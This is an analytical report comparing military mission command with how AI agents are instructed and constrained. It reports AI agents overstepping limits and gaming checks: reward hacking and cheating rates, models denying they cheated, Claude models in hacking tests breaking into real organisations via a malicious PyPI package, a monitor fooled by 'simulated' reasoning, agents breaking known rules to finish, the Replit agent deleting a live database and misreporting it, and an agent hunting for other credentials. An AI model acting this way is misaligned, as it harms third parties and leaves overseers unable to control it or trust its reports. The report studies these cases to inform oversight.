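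Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency shift real authority downwards. Admiral Less, for example, approved Rogers's proposal without the means to check it. At Srebrenica, real authority shifted to Nicolai, in the middle of the chain of command. He discouraged the early requests before Akashi and Janvier could decide on them.

In Ball and Gao's model, a principal can get an agent to investigate by forbidding the action the agent would choose if he knew nothing. This makes ignorance less attractive to the agent. The officers at Ganjgal could default to refusing fire support when they did not know where the friendly troops were. A rule that let them refuse only after trying to locate those troops would have removed that easy option.

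### Misread intent and the choice to ask

Shattuck's company commanders often chose something their superior did not want, with no sign of disloyalty. We can model this as an independent error in the subordinate's reading of the intent, with mean zero and variance σ². The expected loss under full discretion is then *b*² + σ². If *b* and σ are both 0.2, the error doubles the loss to 0.080, barely less than the fixed rule's 0.083. Even a perfectly loyal subordinate, with *b* = 0, does worse than the fixed rule once σ exceeds about 0.29.

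Misreading makes a cap more valuable. Suppose the reading is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or too low. A cap of 0.8 then reduces the loss from 0.080 to 0.045, and a cap of about 0.72 reduces it slightly more. A cap does not help when a subordinate errs by doing too little.

Asking is worthwhile when it avoids more expected loss than the delay causes. If a perfect answer is available, the commander in this example wants to be asked whenever the loss from delay is less than 0.080. The subordinate does not count his bias as an error, so by his own standard his expected loss from acting alone is σ², or 0.040. His loss from asking is *b*², also 0.040, because the answer will stop him going as far as he would like, and the delay adds to that loss. He will not ask unless somebody makes him. He may also be so sure he has understood the intent that it does not occur to him to ask.

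The value of a superior's answer depends on what the superior knows. Waking Moltke on the night before Königgrätz was little trouble for Prince Friedrich Karl, and Moltke brought in a second army. Admiral Less had no information of his own about the airliner, so consulting him did almost nothing to reduce the expected loss.

It also matters whether a superior's silence stops a subordinate or lets him proceed. Under command by permission, the subordinate waits for approval; under command by negation, he announces a plan and carries it out unless a superior objects. *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (2016) points out that an overloaded headquarters has to drop some messages, and that under command by permission every dropped message stops somebody from acting. It adds that an enemy can deliberately increase the load with misleading information.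 Dutchbat's request at 07:45 on 11 July got no answer, and no aircraft attacked. Command by negation protects against a slow headquarters but not against an unwilling one. Dallaire's cable of 11 January announced a plan, so silence would have let the raid go ahead, but New York objected the same evening.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars make a similar distinction between a rule, such as a speed limit, and a standard, such as a duty to drive safely. Whoever writes a rule decides in advance what it requires, while a standard leaves that decision to the people who later apply it to a particular act. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically take more effort to create, and that standards take more effort to interpret, both for the person deciding how to act and for whoever judges the act later. People are also more likely to act as the law intends if they can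 easily find out what it requires. A rule is therefore worth writing for a situation that will come up often or leave no time to think.

At Beirut, the embassy guards' Blue Card included a rule about vehicles, while the airport sentries mostly had to apply a general standard of immediate self-defence. The airport had so much traffic that a vehicle rule for its sentries would have been worth the few hours a staff officer needed to write it.

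Hostile intent is also a standard, and soldiers can misread it in the other direction. The political science blog Duck of Minerva discusses a report that blamed the vague American definition, along with poor application in the field, for "erroneous determinations of hostile intent" in which soldiers killed or injured civilians. Rules produce errors too, because they cover some cases their drafters would have wanted to leave out and miss others they would have included.

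Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by who decides and when, not by how detailed they are, so a rule can be very short. *Rules and Standards in the Application of International Humanitarian Law* draws the same distinction and argues that the law of war has been moving from rules towards standards. If so, soldiers and their commanders have to interpret more for themselves, and courts and inquiries have to judge more afterwards.

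### The models against the cases

Bias explains the Prussian generals' behavior fairly well. Steinmetz was keener to attack than Moltke wanted, and after Spicheren Moltke limited him by reserving the right to assign roads. Alonso and Matouschek note that a superior can always take back a delegated decision, and that a subordinate who expects this may start to act strategically. Steinmetz then hid his headquarters, which fits this pattern.

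The model does worse on the Somme. British infantry officers had no obvious bias, so the model would favour giving them discretion, but they had to keep in step with their artillery, and the model has only one actor. To extend it, suppose that two loyal units each see their own independent θ but not the other's, and add a penalty of *k*(*y*₁ − *y*₂)² for acting differently. The total expected loss is *k*/6 if both have full discretion and 1/6 (1/12 each) if both get the same fixed order. The fixed order is therefore better whenever *k* exceeds 1, however good the two officers are. Armies give this need for coordination as their reason for keeping detailed command for helicopter landings and barrages. Economists have studied the problem at length. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (2026) models organisations whose members all share one objective, so bias can't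 explain why they would centralise.

Squared loss is a poor model of the harm in the Persian Gulf case. It treats doing too much and doing too little as equally bad and assumes that damage grows smoothly with the size of the error, but a missile either hits an airliner or does not. Walton College's *Autonomy Without Alignment Is Fragility* similarly argues that military supply by sea and by land call for different degrees of delegation, because a ship under attack either arrives or sinks, while a land route wears down gradually.

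In Rwanda the difficulty is with the principal, because the model measures every loss by what the principal wants. In January 1994 officials in New York wanted above all to avoid using force, so by that measure holding Dallaire back worked. It was a failure only if judged by the interests of the people the force was there to protect, and the model does not include them.

The models also assume that what the subordinate knows is true. When both sides share a false premise, such as the belief that an approaching aircraft is an F-14, asking corrects bias and misreading but does not correct the shared error. Only someone with a separate source of information can do that, and Carlson, who had one, did not speak up.

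Finally, the cap in the model is a number that both sides read the same way. Suppose the commander sets it at 0.8, with *b* = 0.2, but the subordinate takes it to be 0.5. The expected loss rises from 0.029 to 0.056, which is higher than the 0.040 with no cap. Neither will notice for some time, because the two readings lead to the same action whenever θ is below 0.3. The conflicting readings of the self-defence rules at Beirut went unnoticed in the same way.

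## AI agents instructed by goal

A goal-based instruction tells an AI agent what result the user wants and leaves the method open. The agent may misread what the user meant, as Shattuck's company commanders often misread their superiors, or it may reach the stated result by a method the user would never have agreed to. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programming teams reuse. The agent made room by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

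### Commanding agents by intent

Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that the US armed forces should treat AI agents as subordinates instead of tools. A human commander would give them a mission, an intent, and conditions for giving up or referring a decision upwards. Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, shares his service's worry about losing communications, which would stop agents that depend on a distant data centre from working. The commander would take full responsibility, because an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind.

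Since 2023 he has practised on a small scale with what he calls a task force in his basement, where dozens of agents hunt for underpriced computer hardware. He says he knows agents can receive intent because he failed at giving it, refined it and eventually learned how. But he gives no success rate, nobody checks his results, and a misunderstanding costs him only his own money. Under his cautious plan for the Pentagon, about half a dozen officers would each command agents for a year with a human staff of ten, including a lawyer. They would start with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of physical force.

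Mission command requires competent subordinates, and Nichols would judge agents by the tasks they have completed, but that record is uneven. In tests by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, one Anthropic model completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had managed. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and found that an agent that keeps a memory of its work changes from week to week even if nobody updates it, so old test results may no longer describe it. They think testers can still support narrow claims, such as how an agent behaves within a bounded mission, but not broad ones. A commander would therefore need to keep retesting agents in service.

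*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar proposal. Many scholars want "meaningful human control" over military robots. Hepworth and colleagues object that control assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who manages it closely. They propose that people command the machines instead, by setting the intent and the acceptable risk. But when they check the principles of mission command against what machines can do, they answer "Yes and No" for several. Mutual trust is an obvious difficulty, because it is hard to say what it would mean for an agent to trust its commander.

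Other writers want intent-based command because it is fast. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, assumes AI that can match people at every intellectual task, and predicts that any military that keeps people in the decision loop, or even supervising it, will lose. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a person who approves only the last step chooses from options that algorithms have already narrowed, while approving every step wastes the speed. It proposes building the commander's intent into the software. One officer's paper, which the US Army lists in a collection on AI and mission command, suggests giving drone swarms mission-type orders as pre-programmed profiles. Such profiles sound more like detailed command, because somebody has to decide in advance what the drones will do.

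### Whether the intent survives

Most current agents are built around a language model, which interprets the instruction, breaks the goal into sub-goals and revises them as new information comes in. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that this makes such agents unsuitable for combining sensor data and managing battles when a lethal strike may result.

Suppose a commander tells an agent to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The agent might set sub-goals for monitoring the airspace, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, then reorder them when a new radar track appears. At each step the agent has to interpret again what the commander wanted. It also draws on its memory, so it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to the commander. A rule about when to consult a person does not solve this, because the agent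 has to interpret the rule too.

Davidovic sets a low bar for human judgment, requiring only that it be a key part of any explanation of why one target was hit and another was not. If the model chose the sub-goals, weighed the evidence and decided when to ask, the commander's intent explains too little to meet that bar. A person could not supervise the agent in real time either, because there would be too many decisions. The supervisor would need another AI system, which would do some interpreting of its own.

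Human subordinates also reinterpret intent, and Grant's letter to Sherman cannot explain every skirmish in Georgia. No general could delegate a campaign without letting subordinates form sub-goals, so forming them is not enough to disqualify a subordinate. But an inquiry can question a human officer and hold him responsible, and he may refuse an unethical order. Another paper in the US Army collection warns that this last check could be lost. Nichols adds that a thousand agents may run on the same model and share its faults, whereas one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others.

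Davidovic's argument is therefore strongest for lethal decisions made too quickly for anyone to review. It is much weaker for an agent that edits a document its owner will read before sending. Davidovic accepts that some uses of agents may remain compatible with human control.

### Judgment and rules in the developers' documents

Before any user writes an instruction, the companies that build AI models have to decide how much judgment to allow the models. Anthropic describes the behaviour it wants from its Claude models in a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic generally favours good judgment over fixed rules and explains the reasons for most of its requests, so that Claude can handle cases nobody foresaw. It keeps a few hard limits for the gravest acts, such as helping someone make weapons capable of mass casualties, and no instruction or argument can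 lift them. When Claude meets an obstacle in a long task, Anthropic also asks it to be especially careful before concluding that the situation is unreal or that a safeguard does not apply.

OpenAI relies more on ranking instructions by who gave them, which its Model Spec calls the chain of command. In the late 2025 version, OpenAI's root rules come first, and nobody can override them. System-level, developer and user instructions follow in that order, with default guidelines last. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. It should consider what the writer meant as well as the literal wording. An agent should also stay within an agreed scope of autonomy.

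Both documents resemble a mission order with rules of engagement. They leave room for judgment in ordinary tasks but not for a few acts. They describe what the companies are aiming for, which training does not reliably produce.

### How often agents cheat

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent satisfies the check on a task but defeats the task's purpose. The security company Gray Swan began publishing reward hacking rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios use 11 environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times. They count as cheating any tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with some from InternetUA's *Агенти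 OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

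Chance could easily explain the gap between the top two models, but not the gap between the top and the bottom. Two of Google's models differ by more than 50 percentage points, so a user's good experience giving one model loosely worded goals does not show that another from the same company can be trusted with them.

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute found less variation among five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It tested them on hacking exercises and counted as cheating any attempt to go beyond the task or break its rules, such as searching the internet for a published answer. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. Most of the models would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A commander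 who delegates by intent depends on honest reports afterwards, so the denials may matter as much as the cheating.

Agents also copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34 per cent still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected one. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 per cent of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they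 had earlier seen an empty record.

The first of these results is the most relevant to how to write a goal. Vaid's instruction specified what would get the agents' work accepted rather than what the work was for. An army would have a similar problem if it promoted officers for the number of bridges they reported holding.

Outside the laboratory the evidence is weaker. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had interpreted routine instructions as giving them far more permission than anyone intended. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints from public posts, and an AI classifier labelled 43.4 per cent of them "overeagerness". The classifier rated 40.7 per cent as involving no real damage and 3.4 per cent as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints or counted the tasks that went well, so no failure rate can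 be calculated from them.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

The best-documented failures happened during tests of Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a much longer analysis revising its first explanation.

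All four incidents took place in "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. An outside partner had built the exercises. The instructions stated that each model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. They also did not specify which systems were in scope. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in the commercial versions.

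Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Its task was to hack a fictional company and, according to a document in the exercise, somebody there would regularly install a certain software package. Nobody had yet registered the package's name on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Mythos 5 decided to register the name, publish a malicious package under it and wait. This may have been the intended solution on a simulated PyPI, but Mythos 5 had found credentials that let it reach the real one.

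Mythos 5 then took more than a thousand actions to get a PyPI account. It tried one email provider after another, looked for a phone number to register with, and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Eventually it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked and published the package. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of the machines leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Mythos 5 was preparing another when its session ran out of time.

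The other three incidents took different courses.

- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It tested whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly decided that it was a sealed replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find its flag, looked further afield and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. Four separate runs made the same mistake.
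- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried seven more times, and in the end broke into somebody else's machine.

### What the false briefing explains

Mythos 5's briefing had just told it that there was no internet, so when it found something resembling one, a simulation was a reasonable first guess. In July, Anthropic took the analysis little further than this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

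It later tested how Mythos 5 had handled the evidence that followed. It showed each piece of output from the run, on its own, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly said that it was dealing with a real system in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. At one point it wrote of PyPI's defences against bots, "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be wrong, then said it was fairly confident that this one was simulated.

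Anthropic also edited what the model had seen and reran it from several points in the record. When the edits added stronger signs that the target was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. A mistaken belief cannot explain this, because changing the belief should have changed the behaviour. The crew of the Vincennes may have misread their screens in a similar way, but they had only minutes, while these runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

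It is harder to tell whether Mythos 5 really believed in the simulation. An admission of possible harm appeared in 27 per cent of its answers when it was told they were private, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Attempts to read its internal activity suggested unspoken doubts, though Anthropic calls that evidence weak. METR is conducting an independent investigation, which is needed because Anthropic was examining its own product.

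The configuration error cannot explain a similar incident in a British government test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that it took a series of unauthorised actions online. Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026) reports that agents in the British tests also tried to trick a person into running malicious code.

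Training may be part of the cause. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The other did not, and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version because staff found it more usable, and now regards that choice as a mistake. In a later simulation of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they called it fake.

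The incident also supports Davidovic's doubts about using one AI system to supervise another. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a Claude model, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the written reasoning that everything was simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half of the actions.

### Which changes to the instructions helped

Anthropic's reruns also give some of the best available evidence on what an agent needs to be told.

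| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | No uploads by the original route; 22% of runs looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope | 90% stopped at once |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 40% stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% acted against its site, compared with 69% before |
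| Opus 4.7 | A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted | 23% did, nearly all only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A firm note from the operator prohibiting access | None did |
| Internal model | A way to end an impossible task without penalty | All gave up within four turns of finding the target down |

The information that helped differed by model. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof of that had no effect, but a plain statement about authority stopped it. The internal model needed an acceptable way to fail. Mythos 5 responded to the scope reminder, but the effect faded within a few steps. Soldiers are supposed to remember the commander's intent, but an agent on a task of nearly 2,000 actions may need repeated reminders of its limits.

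The percentages are rough because these reruns start from a few points in a few records, with another Claude model simulating the outside systems. Other researchers are testing the wording of instructions more systematically. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable loopholes in programming tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them, partly to test whether a warning also prevents tricks that the warning's author did not foresee. NIST, the US standards agency, already advises test designers to close loopholes and put clear rules in the prompt.

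Nearly all of this evidence concerns limits, authority and permission to stop. None of Anthropic's changes told the model why the exercise existed, which is the part of an order that mission command values most. An instruction that did so might read:

> Retrieve the flag from the target machine. We want to know whether you can break into a system built for this test, so a flag or password from anywhere else is useless to us. Only the machines listed below are in scope. If the target fails, or you reach a system that is not on the list, stop and tell us. We will count that as a good result.

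The second sentence would have given Opus 4.7 a reason to leave the real company alone even if it thought it had permission. It would probably have done less for Mythos 5, which could have kept insisting that PyPI had been built for the test. The list of machines and the permission to stop would have mattered more for that model, though someone would still have had to check that the list was correct.

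## AI agents instructed by rules, limits and approval requests

Three kinds of safeguard might have kept Anthropic's models out of other companies' systems during the hacking exercises. A written rule, such as a list of permitted machines, works only if the agent reads it correctly and obeys it. A working block on internet traffic would have enforced a limit in software, stopping the connection whatever the agent had concluded. The testers could also have required the agent to get a person's approval before attacking any machine new to it.

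Suppose a café owner has an agent that buys supplies. She can write "spend no more than £500 a week" in its instructions, give it a payment card that stops working at £500, or make it ask her before any purchase over £50. The agent may break the written instruction because it adds up its receipts wrongly or decides that a bargain justifies an exception. The card will stop it at £500, but won't prevent it from spending £499 on the wrong coffee. The approval requirement helps only if the owner reads the requests and the agent doesn't split a £90 order into two orders under £50. The hard limits in Anthropic's constitution are like the written instruction, because they depend on how the model behaves.

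### How many rules a model can follow

Armies keep rules-of-engagement cards short because soldiers have to remember them. A language model can reread its instructions at any time, so a long list might seem harmless.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on writing a business report that had to include up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68 per cent of them. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring agents, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Newer models included all 500 words, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included about 99 per cent of 5,000.

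Including a word is about the easiest rule to follow, and a model that includes 99 per cent of 5,000 words still leaves out 50. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models, mostly cheaper ones, on writing short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules set the length, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The rest required or prohibited particular words. An essay counted as a success only if it obeyed every rule, and the table gives the percentage that did.

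| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Multiplication explains much of this. If a model follows each rule 95 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow all the rules 60 per cent of the time when there are 10, 36 per cent when there are 20, 13 per cent when there are 40 and 2 per cent when there are 80. Qwen 27B's results are close to these figures. Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* and found that failures are nearly independent. But Sonnet 5 did worse than multiplication predicts. Its score with 10 rules implies 77 per cent with 40, but it scored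 only 24 per cent, so the extra rules seem to have made the others harder to follow.

Some rules also contradict each other. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tested three models on up to 20 instructions at once. The models followed a single instruction about 96 per cent of the time. With 20, the share they followed fell to 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20 per cent for GPT-5-mini. In one case, GPT-5-mini was given eight instructions, including one to answer in JSON, a data format. Obeying that instruction made four of the others impossible, and the model dropped them without warning. The drafter is to blame for that, as the UN was when it told Dutchbat to deter attacks but also to put its soldiers' safety first. When Anand and Chattaraj had another model reorganise the instructions and say which should win in a conflict,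 the share GPT-5-mini followed rose by 11 percentage points, but the strongest of the three models did not improve.

Instructions for working agents are longer and more varied than these. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a survey of such tests, includes one from 2025 that used prompts from real agent applications, and the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30 per cent of them. Compliance also fades over a long conversation. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes agents that resume an old task and no longer apply the safety constraints they received earlier. In a 2024 test that Kutomanov cites, restating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 points. In another test, giving the model a harder task to do at the same time hardly affected its compliance with prohibitions, but made it much worse at following requirements about how to end the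 answer. Agents may therefore follow "do not delete anything" more reliably than "finish with a list of what you changed".

### Rules that agents read and then break

Companies often put their policies in the agent's prompt and expect it to apply them to customers. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes the usual test, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop or a telephone company. In some tasks it must refuse the customer's request, and in others it must make the right change to a database. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that even leading models fall well short on the airline tasks when they must succeed in all four attempts. About two thirds of the airline's requirements concern procedure, such as getting the customer's consent or checking a record before changing it. A harmful-content filter would not detect that the agent had skipped one of these steps.

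An agent may also break a rule it understands. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 scenarios, set in seven invented organisations, in which an agent cannot finish its task without breaking a rule. In one, the finance department requires two signatures for a payment, and the payment tool shows that one is missing. The approvers are away and the agent cannot contact them. It can either do part of the job and report back or break the rule to finish it.

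Sometimes the user stated the rule in the instruction, and sometimes it appeared only in an internal document that the task pointed to. In half of the runs with a rule, the agent was also under pressure to finish. Its instructions were not to stop until the work was done, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped. The rates below are averages over 12 open-weight models.

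| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure | Violations under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| An internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Under pressure, 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. Often the agent found the normal route blocked and used an emergency option instead. One agent noted that the documents reserved this option for "re-sending a payment the bank returned", and used it anyway. Agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason. Rules of engagement are meant to hold even when breaking them would help the mission, but these agents put the goal above the rules.

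These rates do not apply to ordinary work, because Lee and colleagues made every task that had a rule impossible to complete without breaking it. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1 per cent of the document rules, while gpt-oss-120b broke 90 per cent. But the gap between the two rows of the table appeared in all 12 models, so anyone delegating to an agent has good reason to copy the few most important rules into the instruction itself. Copying all of them would bring back the problem of long lists.

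*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) describes a similar experiment with three tasks, in which agents under pressure to finish broke fewer rules when a user was engaged with the work. Telling agents to document what they did also reduced violations when no user was present.

### The Replit database

A well-known case outside the laboratory dates from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, and the agent had instructions to make no more changes without his explicit permission. By his account, it still deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data.

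Replit responded with a technical limit rather than a stricter instruction. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. An agent that ignores a code freeze can then destroy only a test copy.

### Permissions that software enforces

Separating two databases is a simple limit. An agent that works across a whole company needs more flexible ones, because it acts for different people and may pass part of the work to other agents. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, list several ways for a person to restrict the authority they hand over:

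- *Scoped* delegation covers only some of the person's own permissions, such as editing proposals but not budgets.
- *Conditional* delegation applies only in certain circumstances, such as while the agent is inside the company's network.
- *Temporal* delegation expires.
- *Depth-bounded* delegation limits how many times agents may pass the authority on.
- *Group* delegation requires several people to agree.

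In Ibrahim and Li's example, Bob lets an agent act for him for one hour. The agent has an active session in the engineering department's workspace and tries to open a design document in an engineering folder. The software checks that Bob may view the folder, that his delegation has not expired, and that the agent's session belongs to the same part of the company as the folder. If all three are true, the document opens. After an hour, or if somebody removes the session, the same request fails. Many existing systems issue the agent a digital token with fixed contents. Ibrahim and Li want software to check current conditions at every request.

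Military superiors attach similar conditions when they approve a rule of engagement for a set period or area. A soldier is still physically able to fire after the period ends, but the software stops Bob's agent from opening the folder unless the agent finds a way round it.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways in which an agent can exceed its authority: using a permission nobody granted, spending over its budget, and acting after its time is up. A computer can check for all three without understanding the task, which makes such limits reliable but also restricts what they can cover.

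Ibrahim and Li concede that nobody can list every action an agent might take, so they mainly restrict which resources it can reach. An agent that may read the engineering folder and send email can send the design to a competitor, using two permissions it legitimately has. The company could block email to outside addresses, but then the agent could not write to a supplier who needs the design. Bob wants the agent to share the design only with people who need it for the project, and software can't check this without judging who needs it.

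An agent can also respond to a limit by looking for another way to get access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of incidents involving Claude Code, the company's coding tool. In one, an agent that was refused access began searching files and settings for other credentials it could use. A well-designed permission system would also have to cover those credentials.

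In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow from management theory the idea that employees have a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they carry out without thinking about them. They argue that for current AI systems this zone covers nearly everything that does not trigger a safety filter. If one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, a small misunderstanding can pass down the chain without any agent questioning it. They want agents to recognise when a request is allowed but ambiguous, and then to challenge it or ask a person.

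### Whether agents ask

Under a rule in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent should refer a decision to a person if its estimated chance of success is below a set threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Software can enforce most of the second and third conditions. Tomašev and colleagues also think irreversible actions, such as sending an email rather than drafting one, need tighter control. The first condition is harder to rely on because it depends on the agent's estimate of its own chances, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident.

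*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that an agent needs and measures whether it notices and asks. Coding agents such as Claude Code already have a tool for asking the user questions, but according to the paper they rarely use it at the right time. Counting questions would reward an agent that asks about everything, so the benchmark's score also depends on whether the questions were needed. Training a medium-sized model to raise this score improved its judgement about when to ask. Training can also discourage questions, as when Anthropic penalised Mythos 5 for asking unnecessary ones.

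In two incidents from Anthropic's log, an agent guessed what the user meant and acted on an interpretation that seemed good enough. One user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to somebody else. Another user asked for help to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent set about deleting the copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

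Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, think the person delegating should settle in advance when the agent must ask. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she approves every reply, the agent is of little use to her, but if she only reviews overall patterns afterwards, she may miss that it has told a journalist about unpublished work. So she writes down her rules and values, and the matters it must refer to her, then reads the logs and revises the list. A human secretary would pick up much of this from training and conversation, as Prussian staff officers did at the war academy, but Baum and colleagues argue that an agent needs it in writing. The method still relies on the agent recognising when a message concerns one of the matters she listed.

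### Whether people read what they approve

Claude Code used to ask its users, by default, before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's account of how it built an alternative, while Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 per cent. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high acceptance rate does not by itself prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than repeated requests to run commands.

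Anthropic therefore tested users' attention directly. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced a permission request with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

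The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their own code. Low stakes are less likely to explain the fall during a session, since the stakes were equally low at the start. Many real users had also stopped reviewing some commands. By June 2026, nearly half of the users of the command-line version had written standing permissions for certain commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

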